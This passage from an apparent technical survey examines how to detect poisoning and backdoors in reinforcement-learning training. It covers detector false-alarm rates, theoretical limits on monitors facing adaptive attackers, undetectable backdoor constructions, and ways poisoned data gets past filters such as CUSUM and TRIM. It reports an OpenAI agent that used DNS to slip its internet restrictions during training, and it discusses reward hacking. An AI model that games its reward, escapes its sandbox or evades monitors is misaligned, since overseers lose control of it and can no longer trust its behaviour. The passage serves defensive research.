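A gradient filter sometimes excludes an honest participant whose environment is unusual, and a monitor on a whole training run will sometimes raise a false alarm, because RL runs also spike, stall and collapse for ordinary reasons. The more often they do, the weaker an alarm is as evidence of poisoning.

### A collapse caused by rounding

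In RL for language models, one program (the inference engine) usually writes the rollouts and another (the training engine) computes the gradients. As *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, rounding differences between the two give the same token slightly different probabilities, even though both load the same weights. For a token a_t that follows the text s_t, the gap is

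δ_t = log π_train(a_t | s_t) − log π_rollout(a_t | s_t)

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) measured this gap in a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average gap was small in every batch, but for a few tokens it came close to 1, so one engine assigned the token about 2.7 times the probability that the other did.

To test whether such gaps can ruin a run, the researchers built a rollout engine, VeXact, whose probabilities match the training engine's exactly. They then ran the same training with VeXact and with vLLM, a standard engine. REINFORCE, in the first row, is the basic policy-gradient method and makes one update per batch.

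| Training run | Reward with the standard engine | Reward with VeXact |
|---|---|---|
| 30B model, REINFORCE | Fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280 | Rose to 0.753 |
| 1.7B model, GRPO, old probabilities recomputed | Fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, recovered partly, then fell to almost zero after step 1,665 | About 0.93 |
| 1.7B model, GRPO, old probabilities passed on | Fell to about 0.4 | About 0.93 |

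These runs had no attacker, but their reward curves look like the work of someone who wanted to degrade the policy.

The two GRPO rows fail for different reasons. GRPO usually makes several updates from each batch, and at each one it divides a token's new probability by its old one. If the training engine recomputes the old probability, the value isn't the one used in sampling, and the resulting error doesn't average out because it differs between tokens with positive and negative advantages. If the inference engine supplies the old probability instead, an update can raise the token's probability as the training engine computes it but leave the inference engine's probability unchanged. In the first ten steps of a run on school mathematics problems, 17.3% of token probabilities moved the wrong way for their advantage, compared with none when using VeXact.

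The usual measurements behaved differently in each setup. Under REINFORCE, the loss and the gradient norm became abnormal at the same time as the reward. With recomputed probabilities, the KL estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, although the reward was already falling, and the gradient norm spiked only later. With passed-on probabilities, the KL estimates rose but the loss had no comparable spike. Because rounding errors don't produce a single pattern, a developer can't clear a run of suspicion by checking whether its curves match a known one.

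A monitor could subtract the gap if it were constant, but papers disagree on whether it is. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the numerical part of the mismatch as approximately fixed during training, and separates it from the gap that arises when rollout machines use out-of-date weights. *Beyond Precision* (2026) reports that the mismatch is not stationary noise, and that halving the learning rate at intervals keeps it at a safe level. A lower learning rate would also slow the learning of a backdoor, so a run that recovers after the rate is cut may still be poisoned.

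A better test is to repeat the training from a checkpoint with matching engines. If the collapse happens again, rounding didn't cause it. The size of the gap also helps identify the cause. A gap of 1 can turn a probability of 5% into about 2% or 14%, but it can't explain a response containing a phrase with a probability of one in a million.

### Other harmless causes

Entropy can collapse because training works. Each reward makes the successful tokens more probable, so the policy samples them more often and training reinforces them again. Entropy falls from 0.69 nats when two tokens are equally likely to 0.06 when one of them has a 99% probability. Once responses to a prompt are nearly identical, they earn the same reward and the gradient shrinks. A backdoor that makes the policy certain of one response would have the same effects on entropy and the gradient for prompts that contain the trigger.

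A new data mix changes the curves faster. Suppose the policy solves 70% of the problems in one dataset, and the run then switches to another dataset where the policy solves 40%. With the 256-prompt batches from the earlier example, the mean reward drops by more than 13 standard errors from one batch to the next. Any change-point test would raise an alarm, but someone checking the record of which data went into each batch could find the cause in minutes.

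Verifiers also break. If all eight responses to a coding prompt are correct but the test server times out on one and returns a reward of 0, training pushes the policy away from that response, just as it would if an attacker had flipped the reward. Rescoring the response would reveal the error in both cases, and the server's log would show whether a timeout caused it.

Rewards can jump because the policy has learned something trivial. Suppose it solves 60% of problems but puts its answers in the required format only 25% of the time, whether or not they are right. Its mean reward is 0.15. The format is easy to learn, so the reward can climb towards 0.60 within a few updates even though the policy is no better at mathematics.

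In games and robotics, a noisy sensor can make states look abnormal. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for Atari agents that treats the activations in the policy's second-to-last layer as one bell-shaped cluster for each action. A state's score is its distance from the nearest cluster:

M(s) = min over c of (f(s) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ_c⁻¹ (f(s) − μ_c)

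Here f(s) is the activation, and μ_c and Σ_c are the mean and covariance of the cluster for action c. Zhang and colleagues want one detector for random noise, deliberate perturbations and images from other games. That suits a developer who only wants to discard bad data, but the alarm doesn't identify the cause. At a 95% confidence level, the method also raises about 50 false alarms in an episode of 1,000 normal states, even if its assumptions hold perfectly.

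Because the clusters move as the policy learns, Zhang and colleagues re-estimate them from a moving window of recent states. They also treat everything from the first half of training as normal, so an attack present from the start would become part of the baseline.

### When the reward itself is flawed

Reward hacking is the hardest of these causes to distinguish from poisoning, because the policy learns the same way in both cases. A few rollouts earn a high reward for something the developer doesn't want, and training makes such rollouts more common. The reward rises and its spread narrows, as with Guo and colleagues' poisoned prompts.

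In a well-known example of reward hacking from 2016, recounted by Colville in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an OpenAI agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Colville also quotes a June 2026 paper in which Alibaba's Qwen team concludes that reward hacking is the inevitable result of optimising for long enough towards an imperfect objective. If that is right, many honest runs will contain some reward hacking.

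*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulated environments. In one environment, a policy controlled some of the cars on a motorway. The goal was short commutes, but the reward measured average speed. Small policies let their cars merge from the slip road, but larger ones stopped the cars before they could merge, so the many cars already on the motorway drove faster and the stopped ones never arrived.

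The true reward fell in five of the nine cases as Pan and colleagues made the policies more capable. In four of those, it fell suddenly once the policy passed a certain size. These drops appeared between policies of different sizes, so they don't prove that a sudden drop will happen partway through a single run. But a developer who moves to a larger model could see a sudden change in behaviour with no attacker involved.

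### An early test for abnormal policies

Because the true reward is often unavailable, Pan and colleagues proposed a detection task called Polynomaly. The detector receives a trusted policy of moderate skill and must decide whether another policy is acceptable or problematic. Their baseline detectors run the suspect policy and, every few steps, compare its action probabilities with the trusted policy's in the same state. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence or the Hellinger distance, two standard ways to compare distributions, then take either the mean or the range of these values over the rollout.

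AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing gets 50%. The third column gives the F1 of a detector that flags everything, calculated from the number of problematic policies.

| Flawed reward | Problematic policies | F1 if all are flagged | Mean Jensen-Shannon: AUROC, best F1 | Range of Hellinger: AUROC, best F1 |
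|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging traffic, wrong weights | 7 of 10 | 0.82 | 81.0%, 0.82 | 76.2%, 0.82 |
| Merging traffic, speed measured only near the merge | 9 of 16 | 0.72 | 74.6%, 0.82 | 57.1%, 0.72 |
| Merging traffic, speed instead of commute time | 7 of 23 | 0.47 | 52.7%, 0.58 | 71.4%, 0.84 |
| Traffic bottleneck, wrong weights | 9 of 12 | 0.86 | 88.9%, 0.90 | 74.1%, 0.86 |
| COVID policy, political cost ignored | 6 of 13 | 0.63 | 45.2%, 0.71 | 88.1%, 0.92 |

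In four of the ten results, the detector's best F1 is no better than the F1 from flagging every policy (third column), though several of the scores look respectable on their own. Pan and colleagues also chose the threshold for each F1 after seeing the labels, which inflates the scores. They acknowledge that no detector did well on all five tasks.

The best result, 0.92 on the COVID task, corresponds to catching all six problematic policies and wrongly flagging one of the seven acceptable ones. Later methods such as Gradient Fingerprint examine how training on a response would change the policy instead of how the policy acts, but they still detect the use of a loophole regardless of who created it.

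### How many alarms would be correct?

Across the five Polynomaly tasks, 38 of the 74 policies were problematic. Poisoned training runs are presumably much rarer. Suppose 1 run in 1,000 is poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of poisoned runs and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones. In 100,000 runs, it would catch 90 of the 100 poisoned runs and flag 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8%, would be correct.

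Catching more poisoned runs would hardly increase the share of alarms that are correct. Catching all of them would raise it to only 9%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

Reward hacking would cause many more false alarms. If 1 honest run in 10 hacks its reward, and the detector flags those runs at the same rate as poisoned ones, it raises nearly 9,900 false alarms and fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct.

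The same detector's alarms are more often correct when it checks individual samples in a poisoned dataset. If 200 of 10,000 samples are poisoned, it flags 180 poisoned samples and 98 clean ones, so about 65% of its alarms are correct. The improvement comes entirely from the higher share of poisoned cases, 2% instead of 0.1%. In a clean dataset of the same size, it would flag about 100 samples, all of them false alarms.

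The number of flags can itself be evidence. If a developer knew that the detector flags 1% of clean samples and so expected about 100 flags, 278 would be far more than chance would explain. But the developer would have to measure that rate on similar data, because GradSentry's false-positive rate varied more than tenfold between datasets.

A false-alarm rate is also hard to interpret without knowing how often the detector runs. If it checks 160 batches, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 80% of honest runs will raise at least one. To keep the rate at 1% per run, the threshold would have to be strict enough to produce only about one false alarm per 16,000 batches.

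A second test can recover much of the lost precision. If another detector with the same error rates examines the flagged runs, 81 poisoned and about 10 honest runs remain, so 89% of the final alarms are correct. This calculation assumes that the two detectors make their errors independently. An honest run with bad rounding errors could easily set off both a reward monitor and a gradient monitor, so the second test should use a different kind of evidence.

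### What would point to an attacker?

Records of origin are the most useful. If a rescored rollout gets a different reward, the developer can check whether someone edited the verifier, when, and from which account. If the verifier has behaved the same way since its first release, a design flaw is more likely than tampering.

If one data source supplies 5% of the prompts but 60% of the flagged rollouts, the developer knows where to look first. This concentration doesn't prove intent, because a careless uploader whose coding tasks have weak tests would produce the same pattern.

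The developer can also test whether the behaviour depends on a trigger. Suppose a coding model starts writing programs that pass the visible tests without solving the task. If it does this wherever the tests are weak, and stops when they are strict, the cause is probably the reward. If it does this only when the prompt contains an unrelated phrase, and continues under strict tests, somebody may have planted the phrase. The link could also be accidental. For example, if all the tasks with weak tests come from one website and begin with the same standard heading, the model may learn to cheat when it sees the heading.

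An attacker could also upload tasks with weak tests on purpose, relying on reward hacking to corrupt the model. The training data and every measurement would be the same as if the uploader had been careless. Only evidence about the uploader, such as other accounts or earlier uploads, could show whether the weak tests were deliberate.

### Sabotage at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had interfered with model training in its commercialisation technology team. Lv reports in *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training* that the company had dismissed him in August and said the project was unaffected. Its later disciplinary notice described a significant waste of resources. Chen reports in *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project* that the notice accused him of tampering with code because he was unhappy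 with how the team shared its resources, and that ByteDance rejected rumours of losses in the tens of millions of dollars.

The two sides still disagree about what happened. ifeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) reports that the former intern admits making a colleague's jobs stop or hang about five times over roughly ten days. Former colleagues allege that he disrupted two projects for four months. A court ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan for breach of contract and dismissed ByteDance's claim for 8 million. ByteDance's appeal is pending.

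Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) describes the traces the colleagues reported and stresses that their account is one-sided. In the first project, an image generator produced only noise, and a researcher spent weeks adjusting settings and checking the storage system. The colleagues say that someone had scrambled the text features used in training without changing their overall magnitude, so the automatic checks found nothing. In the second project, a video generator, the loss spiked and runs broke off after two or three hours. One machine in a hundred would fail and then pass every test when tested alone, so engineers suspected the hardware. The colleagues also allege that altered code sent a normal gradient norm to the dashboard while the training used larger gradients.

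The discovery came by chance on July 30, 2024, when someone investigating a machine that kept failing noticed changes in the data-loading code of PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks. The colleagues said login records showed that only the machine's owners and the intern had logged in. Routinely comparing installed files with the official versions could have revealed the changes much earlier, whatever the training curves looked like.

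If the colleagues are right, the team had plenty of alarms and explained them away, which is reasonable when hardware faults are common and sabotage is almost unheard of. The alleged scrambling of features would count as poisoning because it changes what a model learns from, but stopping a colleague's job, which the intern admits, would not. The reports describe training of image and video generators rather than RL, and nobody alleges a backdoor.

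### An agent that reached the internet

OpenAI's incident of September 20, 2026 happened in an RL run. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* summarises the company's report. The agent had to identify a person from clues, using a stored copy of the web without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found that the system for looking up internet addresses (DNS) could still reach the outside world, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. After the chatbot correctly answered a test question about the capital of France, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which contained clues from the task.

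A monitor flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert.

OpenAI classed the behaviour as misalignment, not ordinary reward hacking, and said that the reward already penalised it correctly, so a monitor that looked for suspiciously high rewards would have found nothing. It wasn't poisoning either, since no outsider had altered the data or the rewards, but the incident did open a possible route for poisoning because text from an outside service entered a rollout.

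OpenAI responded by pausing training and tool use for its most capable models. If training resumed on October 1, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports, the interruption lasted 11 days. A laboratory that reacted this way to every alarm would need false alarms to be rare.

### What laboratories disclose about monitoring

Laboratories' public accounts in 2026 mostly concern what agents do during training. In August, OpenAI said it had paused RL on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tested its research environments and expanded its monitoring coverage. IT-Administrator's *Nach KI-Ausbrüchen* lists stronger isolation of the environments, simulated attacks by OpenAI's own models, and wider monitoring of chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. These measures could catch an agent that plans to break out,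 but they are less suited to a backdoor like that of Guo and colleagues, in which the policy openly does what the poisoned prompt asks.

According to Colville, Chinese laboratories' technical papers describe agents that exploited network access their environments already allowed, and some that crashed internal infrastructure, but none reports an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment. He warns that many Chinese laboratories withhold details of their internal safety tests, and that neither China nor the United States requires public disclosure of such incidents.

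To judge a monitor, outsiders would need to know how many alerts it raises in runs where nothing is wrong. OpenAI's 15-minute figure measures speed in a single case, and a monitor that sent its reviewers a hundred harmless alerts a day could have been just as fast.

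## How much can an attacker who knows the detector still do?

A monitor that rarely raises false alarms can still miss an adaptive attacker, who knows which measurements it uses and keeps them within their normal range. The best possible detector's performance depends on how much the tampering changes the records it receives.

### A limit on every detector

Let P be the probability distribution of the records from a clean run and Q the distribution from a poisoned one. Every detector obeys

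true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL / 2)

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no records in common. The first inequality holds because an alarm is an event, and its probability is the true-positive rate under Q and the false-positive rate under P. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2022) uses a bound of this kind on a different problem, telling whether a given sample was in a model's training data.

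KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which training libraries also log to compare two policies. Here it is the average of log(Q/P) over records drawn from Q. The second inequality, Pinsker's, is convenient because KL divergences add across independent observations.

Suppose the records are independent draws from a normal distribution and the attacker shifts the mean by 0.01 standard deviations. Each record adds 0.01²/2 = 0.00005 to the KL divergence. A thousand records give a divergence of 0.05, so the gap between the two rates is at most √0.025, or about 0.16. Ten thousand records give a divergence of 0.5, so the gap is at most √0.25, or 0.5. The last two columns of the table show what the best detector achieves in this example.

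| Observations | KL | Limit from √(KL/2) | Largest possible gap | Best true-positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 2% |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 5 | None (above 1) | 0.89 | 80% |

The limit is loose at low false-positive rates. With 10,000 observations and a 1% false-positive rate, it allows a true-positive rate of 51%, although no detector can exceed 9%. It also becomes useless for long records. *On f-Divergences* (2018) notes that an inequality by Bretagnolle and Huber is tighter once the KL divergence exceeds 1.594, which happens here after about 32,000 observations.

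A detector can find even a small difference between clean and poisoned records if the difference stays constant and there are enough records. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves this with a counting argument. If the total variation distance for one record is δ, some event has probability p in clean records and p + δ in poisoned ones, and a detector can count how often it occurs. With δ = 0.01 and 100,000 independent records, the detection rate exceeds the false-alarm rate by at least 0.98. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives the general rule that the number of samples needed grows like 1/δ².

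However, an attacker who knows how much data the monitor collects can reduce the shift in each observation to match. With a million observations instead of 10,000, a shift of 0.001 standard deviations keeps the KL divergence at 0.5. The sum of all the shifts still rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000 standard deviations.

The calculation also favours the defender by assuming they know the clean distribution and the direction of the shift. The stealthy bandit attack worked because the defender lacked that knowledge. In full RL, the clean distribution changes as the policy learns, and successive records aren't independent.

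### How long an attack can run

When a monitor runs continuously, the attacker may care more about the delay before an alarm than about the final detection rate. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) studies an attacker who changes a trained agent's actions before they reach the environment. Russo and Proutiere measure stealth by I, the average KL divergence per step between what the agent observes with and without the attack. If a monitor averages one false alarm every N steps, its worst-case average delay in detecting an attack is at least about ln(N)/I for large N.

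If the monitor allows one false alarm per million observations, ln(N) is 13.8. A shift of 0.01 standard deviations gives I = 0.00005 and a delay of about 276,000 observations, compared with about 28 for a shift of one standard deviation. CUSUM, a standard change-point test, comes close to this limit when N is large. It adds up the evidence for an attack at each step, restarts from zero whenever the sum turns negative, and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold.

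Russo and Proutiere also criticise the common practice of calling an attack stealthy because each change is small, without considering how the environment normally behaves or which detector the victim uses.

Some harmful attacks leave no statistical trace in what the victim sees. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) calls these perfect illusory attacks and, like Russo and Proutiere, studies agents after training. Suppose an object appears equally often on a robot's left and right, and the attacker swaps left and right in the camera image. The distribution of images stays the same, but the robot reaches the wrong way every time. A record of whether the robot grasped the object would expose the attack.

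### What a richer record adds

The bound applies to the data the monitor receives, which may omit much of what happened in the run. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) states it for a monitor that sees only selected variables or counters from a run. If healthy and failing runs produce the same values for these, no detector limited to them can distinguish the two.

Suppose an attacker swaps the rewards of one correct and one wrong response in a batch. The batch mean is unchanged, so the TV is 0 for a detector that sees only the mean. A detector that also has the responses and a protected verifier finds both wrong rewards, and the TV is 1 if the verifier is deterministic. Adding data to a record never lowers the limit, although a detector may need more clean examples to use the added data.

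An attacker whom the detector limits to small changes may still be able to plant a backdoor. Lowering the agent's average return requires changing its behaviour in many situations, whereas a backdoor changes it only when the trigger appears. SleeperNets altered as few as 0.0006% of observations in one environment.

A small share of altered records doesn't guarantee a small TV, though. Suppose 200 of 8,200 prompts are poisoned and all 200 have a feature the defender counts. If half of all clean prompts also have it, the expected count rises from 4,100 to 4,200, or about 2.2 standard deviations. If only 1% of clean prompts have it, the count rises from 82 to 280, or about 22 standard deviations. To avoid detection, the poisoned prompts therefore have to look ordinary in every respect the defender might check. A common phrase would be harder to notice as a trigger, but it would also set off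 the backdoor in ordinary use.

### Tasks that resist cheap poisoning

An attacker also has to make the poison work, which in some tasks takes a lot of tampering even without a detector. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* identifies exactly which linear MDPs have this property. In a linear MDP, a list of d numbers φ(s, a) describes each action a in state s. The expected reward at step h of an episode is a weighted sum of these numbers, φ(s, a)·θ_h, and the next-state probabilities are also linear in φ.

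The paper calls a task attackable for a target policy π† if, against any learner whose average regret shrinks to zero, an attacker can make the learner follow π† in nearly all of T episodes while the total change to the rewards grows more slowly than T. To find out, one looks for false reward weights θ† that make the margin ε as large as possible under three conditions:

- Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε for every other action a
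- φ(s, π†(s))·θ†_h = φ(s, π†(s))·θ_h
- the length of θ†_h is at most √d

The first two conditions apply at every step and in every state that the target policy visits. Q† is the expected return under the false rewards. The target action must look better than every alternative by at least ε, its own rewards must stay true, and the false weights can't be arbitrarily large. The task is attackable if and only if the largest ε that meets these conditions is above zero. The second condition limits how much the attacker has to change, because the victim of a successful attack takes the target action nearly all the time, and changing that action's reward would require tampering in every episode.

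In a one-step task, the actions' features can prevent an attack. Suppose the target action has features (0.5, 0) and a true reward of 0.3, so the first weight must be 0.6. If a better action has features (1, 0), its reward is 0.6, and the attacker can't lower it without also lowering the target's reward. If the better action instead has features (0.5, 0.5), the attacker can set the second weight to −0.4, which lowers that action's reward to 0.1 and makes the target look best.

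When the largest ε is negative, the proof shows that LSVI-UCB, a standard learner, resists every attack whose total tampering grows more slowly than T. Other learners might not, and an attacker whose total tampering grows in proportion to T could still succeed.

The experiments used three simulated control tasks. Because these aren't linear, the researchers trained a model to produce a linear representation of each. Training is random, so the same task gave some representations that the test classed as vulnerable and others as robust. The researchers attacked 100 of each kind per task, for up to 20,000 episodes. In Half-Cheetah, for example, the attacker wanted a running robot to run backwards.

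| Task | Predicted vulnerable: attack reached its goal | Predicted robust: attack failed |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were good, but attackers still reached their goal in 7% to 12% of the cases classed as robust. According to the paper's conclusion, the test predicts attacks on the original environments. However, the experiments ran on the learned representations, and an earlier passage says that guarantees may not hold beyond them. A developer would also have to guess the attacker's target policy before running the test. The test measures how much effort an attack requires, so it doesn't show whether a low-effort attack would be visible.

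### Poisoning a world model

Some agents plan with a world model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) describes an attack on such agents while developers adapt the world model to new data. The attacker could change the recorded next state in 10% of 5,000 transitions but did not change the actions or rewards. In the main experiments, the attacker knew the model's architecture, starting weights and training loss, and could collect clean data from the environment.

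The first of the two main defences tested against the attack was a CUSUM detector, which added up the world model's prediction errors along each trajectory. On a task where a robot arm pushes an object, it caught 40% of an aggressive version of the attack at a false-positive rate of 6%, but only 8% of the stealthier version used in the main experiments. On a humanoid walking task, it caught 10% of the stealthier version at a false-positive rate of 10%, which is no better than raising alarms at random.

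The second defence, TRIM, drops the transitions with the largest prediction errors during training. When it dropped 20% of the transitions, the attack on the walking humanoid did even more damage. Hu and colleagues suspect that TRIM discarded clean transitions and kept poisoned ones. If all 1,000 discarded transitions were clean, the poisoned share would rise from 10% to 12.5%.

Across twelve tasks, the attack reduced the average return by 4% to 25%. For four of these tasks, the table compares the attack with random changes to the same number of transitions.

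| Task | Clean return | After random changes | After the attack | Loss from the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 838 | 830 | 806 | 4% |
| Humanoid walk | 868 | 826 | 775 | 11% |
| Dog run | 637 | 607 | 478 | 25% |
| Push | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 8% |

On the push task, one of the two tasks with reported CUSUM results, random changes did twice as much damage as the planned attack. The paper describes the losses as substantial, which is fair for the dog run task but less so for several others. The attack was run with settings that favoured stealth, and less careful versions did more harm.

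CUSUM's failure doesn't prove that the attack was undetectable, because the gap a detector achieves is only a lower bound on TV. On push, the training data's average deviation from the reference model's predictions barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.081, but the world model's own prediction error on new transitions rose from 0.080 to 0.171 after fine-tuning. Testing the model on trusted transitions before deployment could have caught that increase. Hu and colleagues don't claim that the finished model is indistinguishable from a clean one, and they acknowledge that stronger detectors might work.

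A defender who stores whole trajectories can also check that each recorded next state matches the starting state of the following transition. Changing only one of these two copies leaves a mismatch. A version of the attack that kept the copies consistent still reduced the humanoid's return to 784 while altering 5% of transitions.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that some backdoors can escape every practical test. In their setting, a client pays an untrusted company to train a classifier. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the classifier's answer on any input by slightly altering that input.

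Their first result shows how to hide a backdoor in any classifier, but only from testers who can't look inside it. The backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are easy to check and assumed to be infeasible to forge. Someone who can only submit inputs has no practical way to find one on which the backdoored classifier and the original differ. But the signature check is in the weights, and *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that someone who inspects them can easily find it.

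The second result also covers testers who have all the weights and the training data. It applies to networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random. The company runs the training algorithm honestly but draws those weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Telling them from ordinary random weights would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be intractable or, in another kind of network, sparse PCA (finding a faint pattern spread over a few coordinates of noisy data), which researchers also believe to be hard.

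These results apply only to detectors with limited computing power. The TV between the two models may be close to 1, so a detector with unlimited time might succeed. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove a stronger kind of undetectability for deeper networks with a frozen random first layer. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the TV is at most about √(m/n), where the first layer reduces n inputs to m outputs. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1, so even a detector with unlimited computing power would do only about 10 percentage points better than random alarms. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce nearly the same output. They also report that one of the 2022 constructions gives its owner no real advantage, because someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the model at least as well.

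A monitor of the whole training process would also fail against the random-layer backdoor if it logged only gradients and weights. After the random draw, the trainer computes everything honestly, and anyone with the data and the random numbers can repeat the calculation, so the log contains nothing new. But a monitor could also control where the random numbers come from. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client supply them, that the trainer prove it sampled them correctly, or that several servers generate them jointly. Token-DiFR needs a trusted source for its seeds for the same reason. Proving that every step was correct would take the trainer much more computation than ordinary training, and it works only if the client already knows which algorithm the trainer should run.

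The proofs don't cover an attacker who alters prompts, rollouts or rewards. Goldwasser and colleagues suspect, but don't prove, that poisoned data would usually fail to meet their standard of undetectability, because existing tests on the data's statistical structure catch known attacks. The proofs also don't cover policies that developers train at every layer through thousands of updates. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 result needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which gives the tester a clear idea of what clean weights look like. A pretrained language model has no such distribution. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their random-layer backdoors could survive further training.

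### One poisoned dataset against five filters

Research on supervised learning had already shown that detectors can do poorly against an attacker who plans for them. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) tested five filters that remove unusual training examples. Two removed points far from the centre of their class, and the others used training loss, nearest neighbours and singular values. Each filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, while the attacker could add poisoned examples equal to only 3% of the clean data.

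The older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried all failed against these filters, but their own new attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's from 12% to 29%. They counted an attack as successful only if the same poisoned dataset did serious damage against every filter. Poisoned points that sit close together look normal to a nearest-neighbour filter, and the attacker can also keep them within the other filters' limits. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the weakness of such filters to their assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones.

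The setup favored the attacker. The models were linear classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the training procedure and the test set. Some poisoned examples might also have looked odd to a person, since a list of word counts need not correspond to a grammatical sentence. But the filters had an advantage over an RL monitor, because they could examine the whole dataset before training began.

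### Does combining detectors help?

Suppose a developer runs five detectors, each of which catches half of all attacks and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs, and investigates whenever any of them raises an alarm. If their errors are independent, all five miss an attack with probability 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97% of attacks and wrongly flag about 4.9% of clean runs.

If all five miss the same attacks, the combination still catches only half. An adaptive attacker can lower that further by designing the attack around each detector until none flags poisoned runs more often than clean ones. The combination would then flag about 5% of poisoned and clean runs alike, even if the detectors' errors were independent. The attack by Koh and colleagues came close to this. They ran the filters separately, so they didn't measure what a combination would catch, but points that pass each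 filter's limits would also pass all five together, unless running the filters in sequence changes those limits.

The bound also applies to combinations of detectors, because a set of detectors with a rule for combining their alarms is a detector. In the example with 1,000 observations, a hundred detectors that all read those observations can't achieve a gap above 0.13. A second detector can raise the limit only if it uses new information. CUSUM and TRIM both relied on prediction errors from a reference model, so an attack that kept those errors normal could get past both.

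Extra detectors may still make an attack less damaging. If they only raise alarms, each one gives the attacker another condition to satisfy. This can't increase the maximum damage from an undetected attack, and will often reduce it. In the five-cell Q-learning example of Zhang and colleagues, keeping each reward change small to make it less conspicuous made the attack much slower. Filters are riskier than alarms because they change the training data, and the TRIM result suggests that an attacker can exploit this.

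Knowing the detector helps an attacker less when part of it is random. If the developer picks which rewards to rescore at random, and only after the attacker has committed to the changes, the attacker can't avoid the audit by knowing how it works. Poisoned prompts with correct rewards, like those of Guo and colleagues, would still pass the audit.
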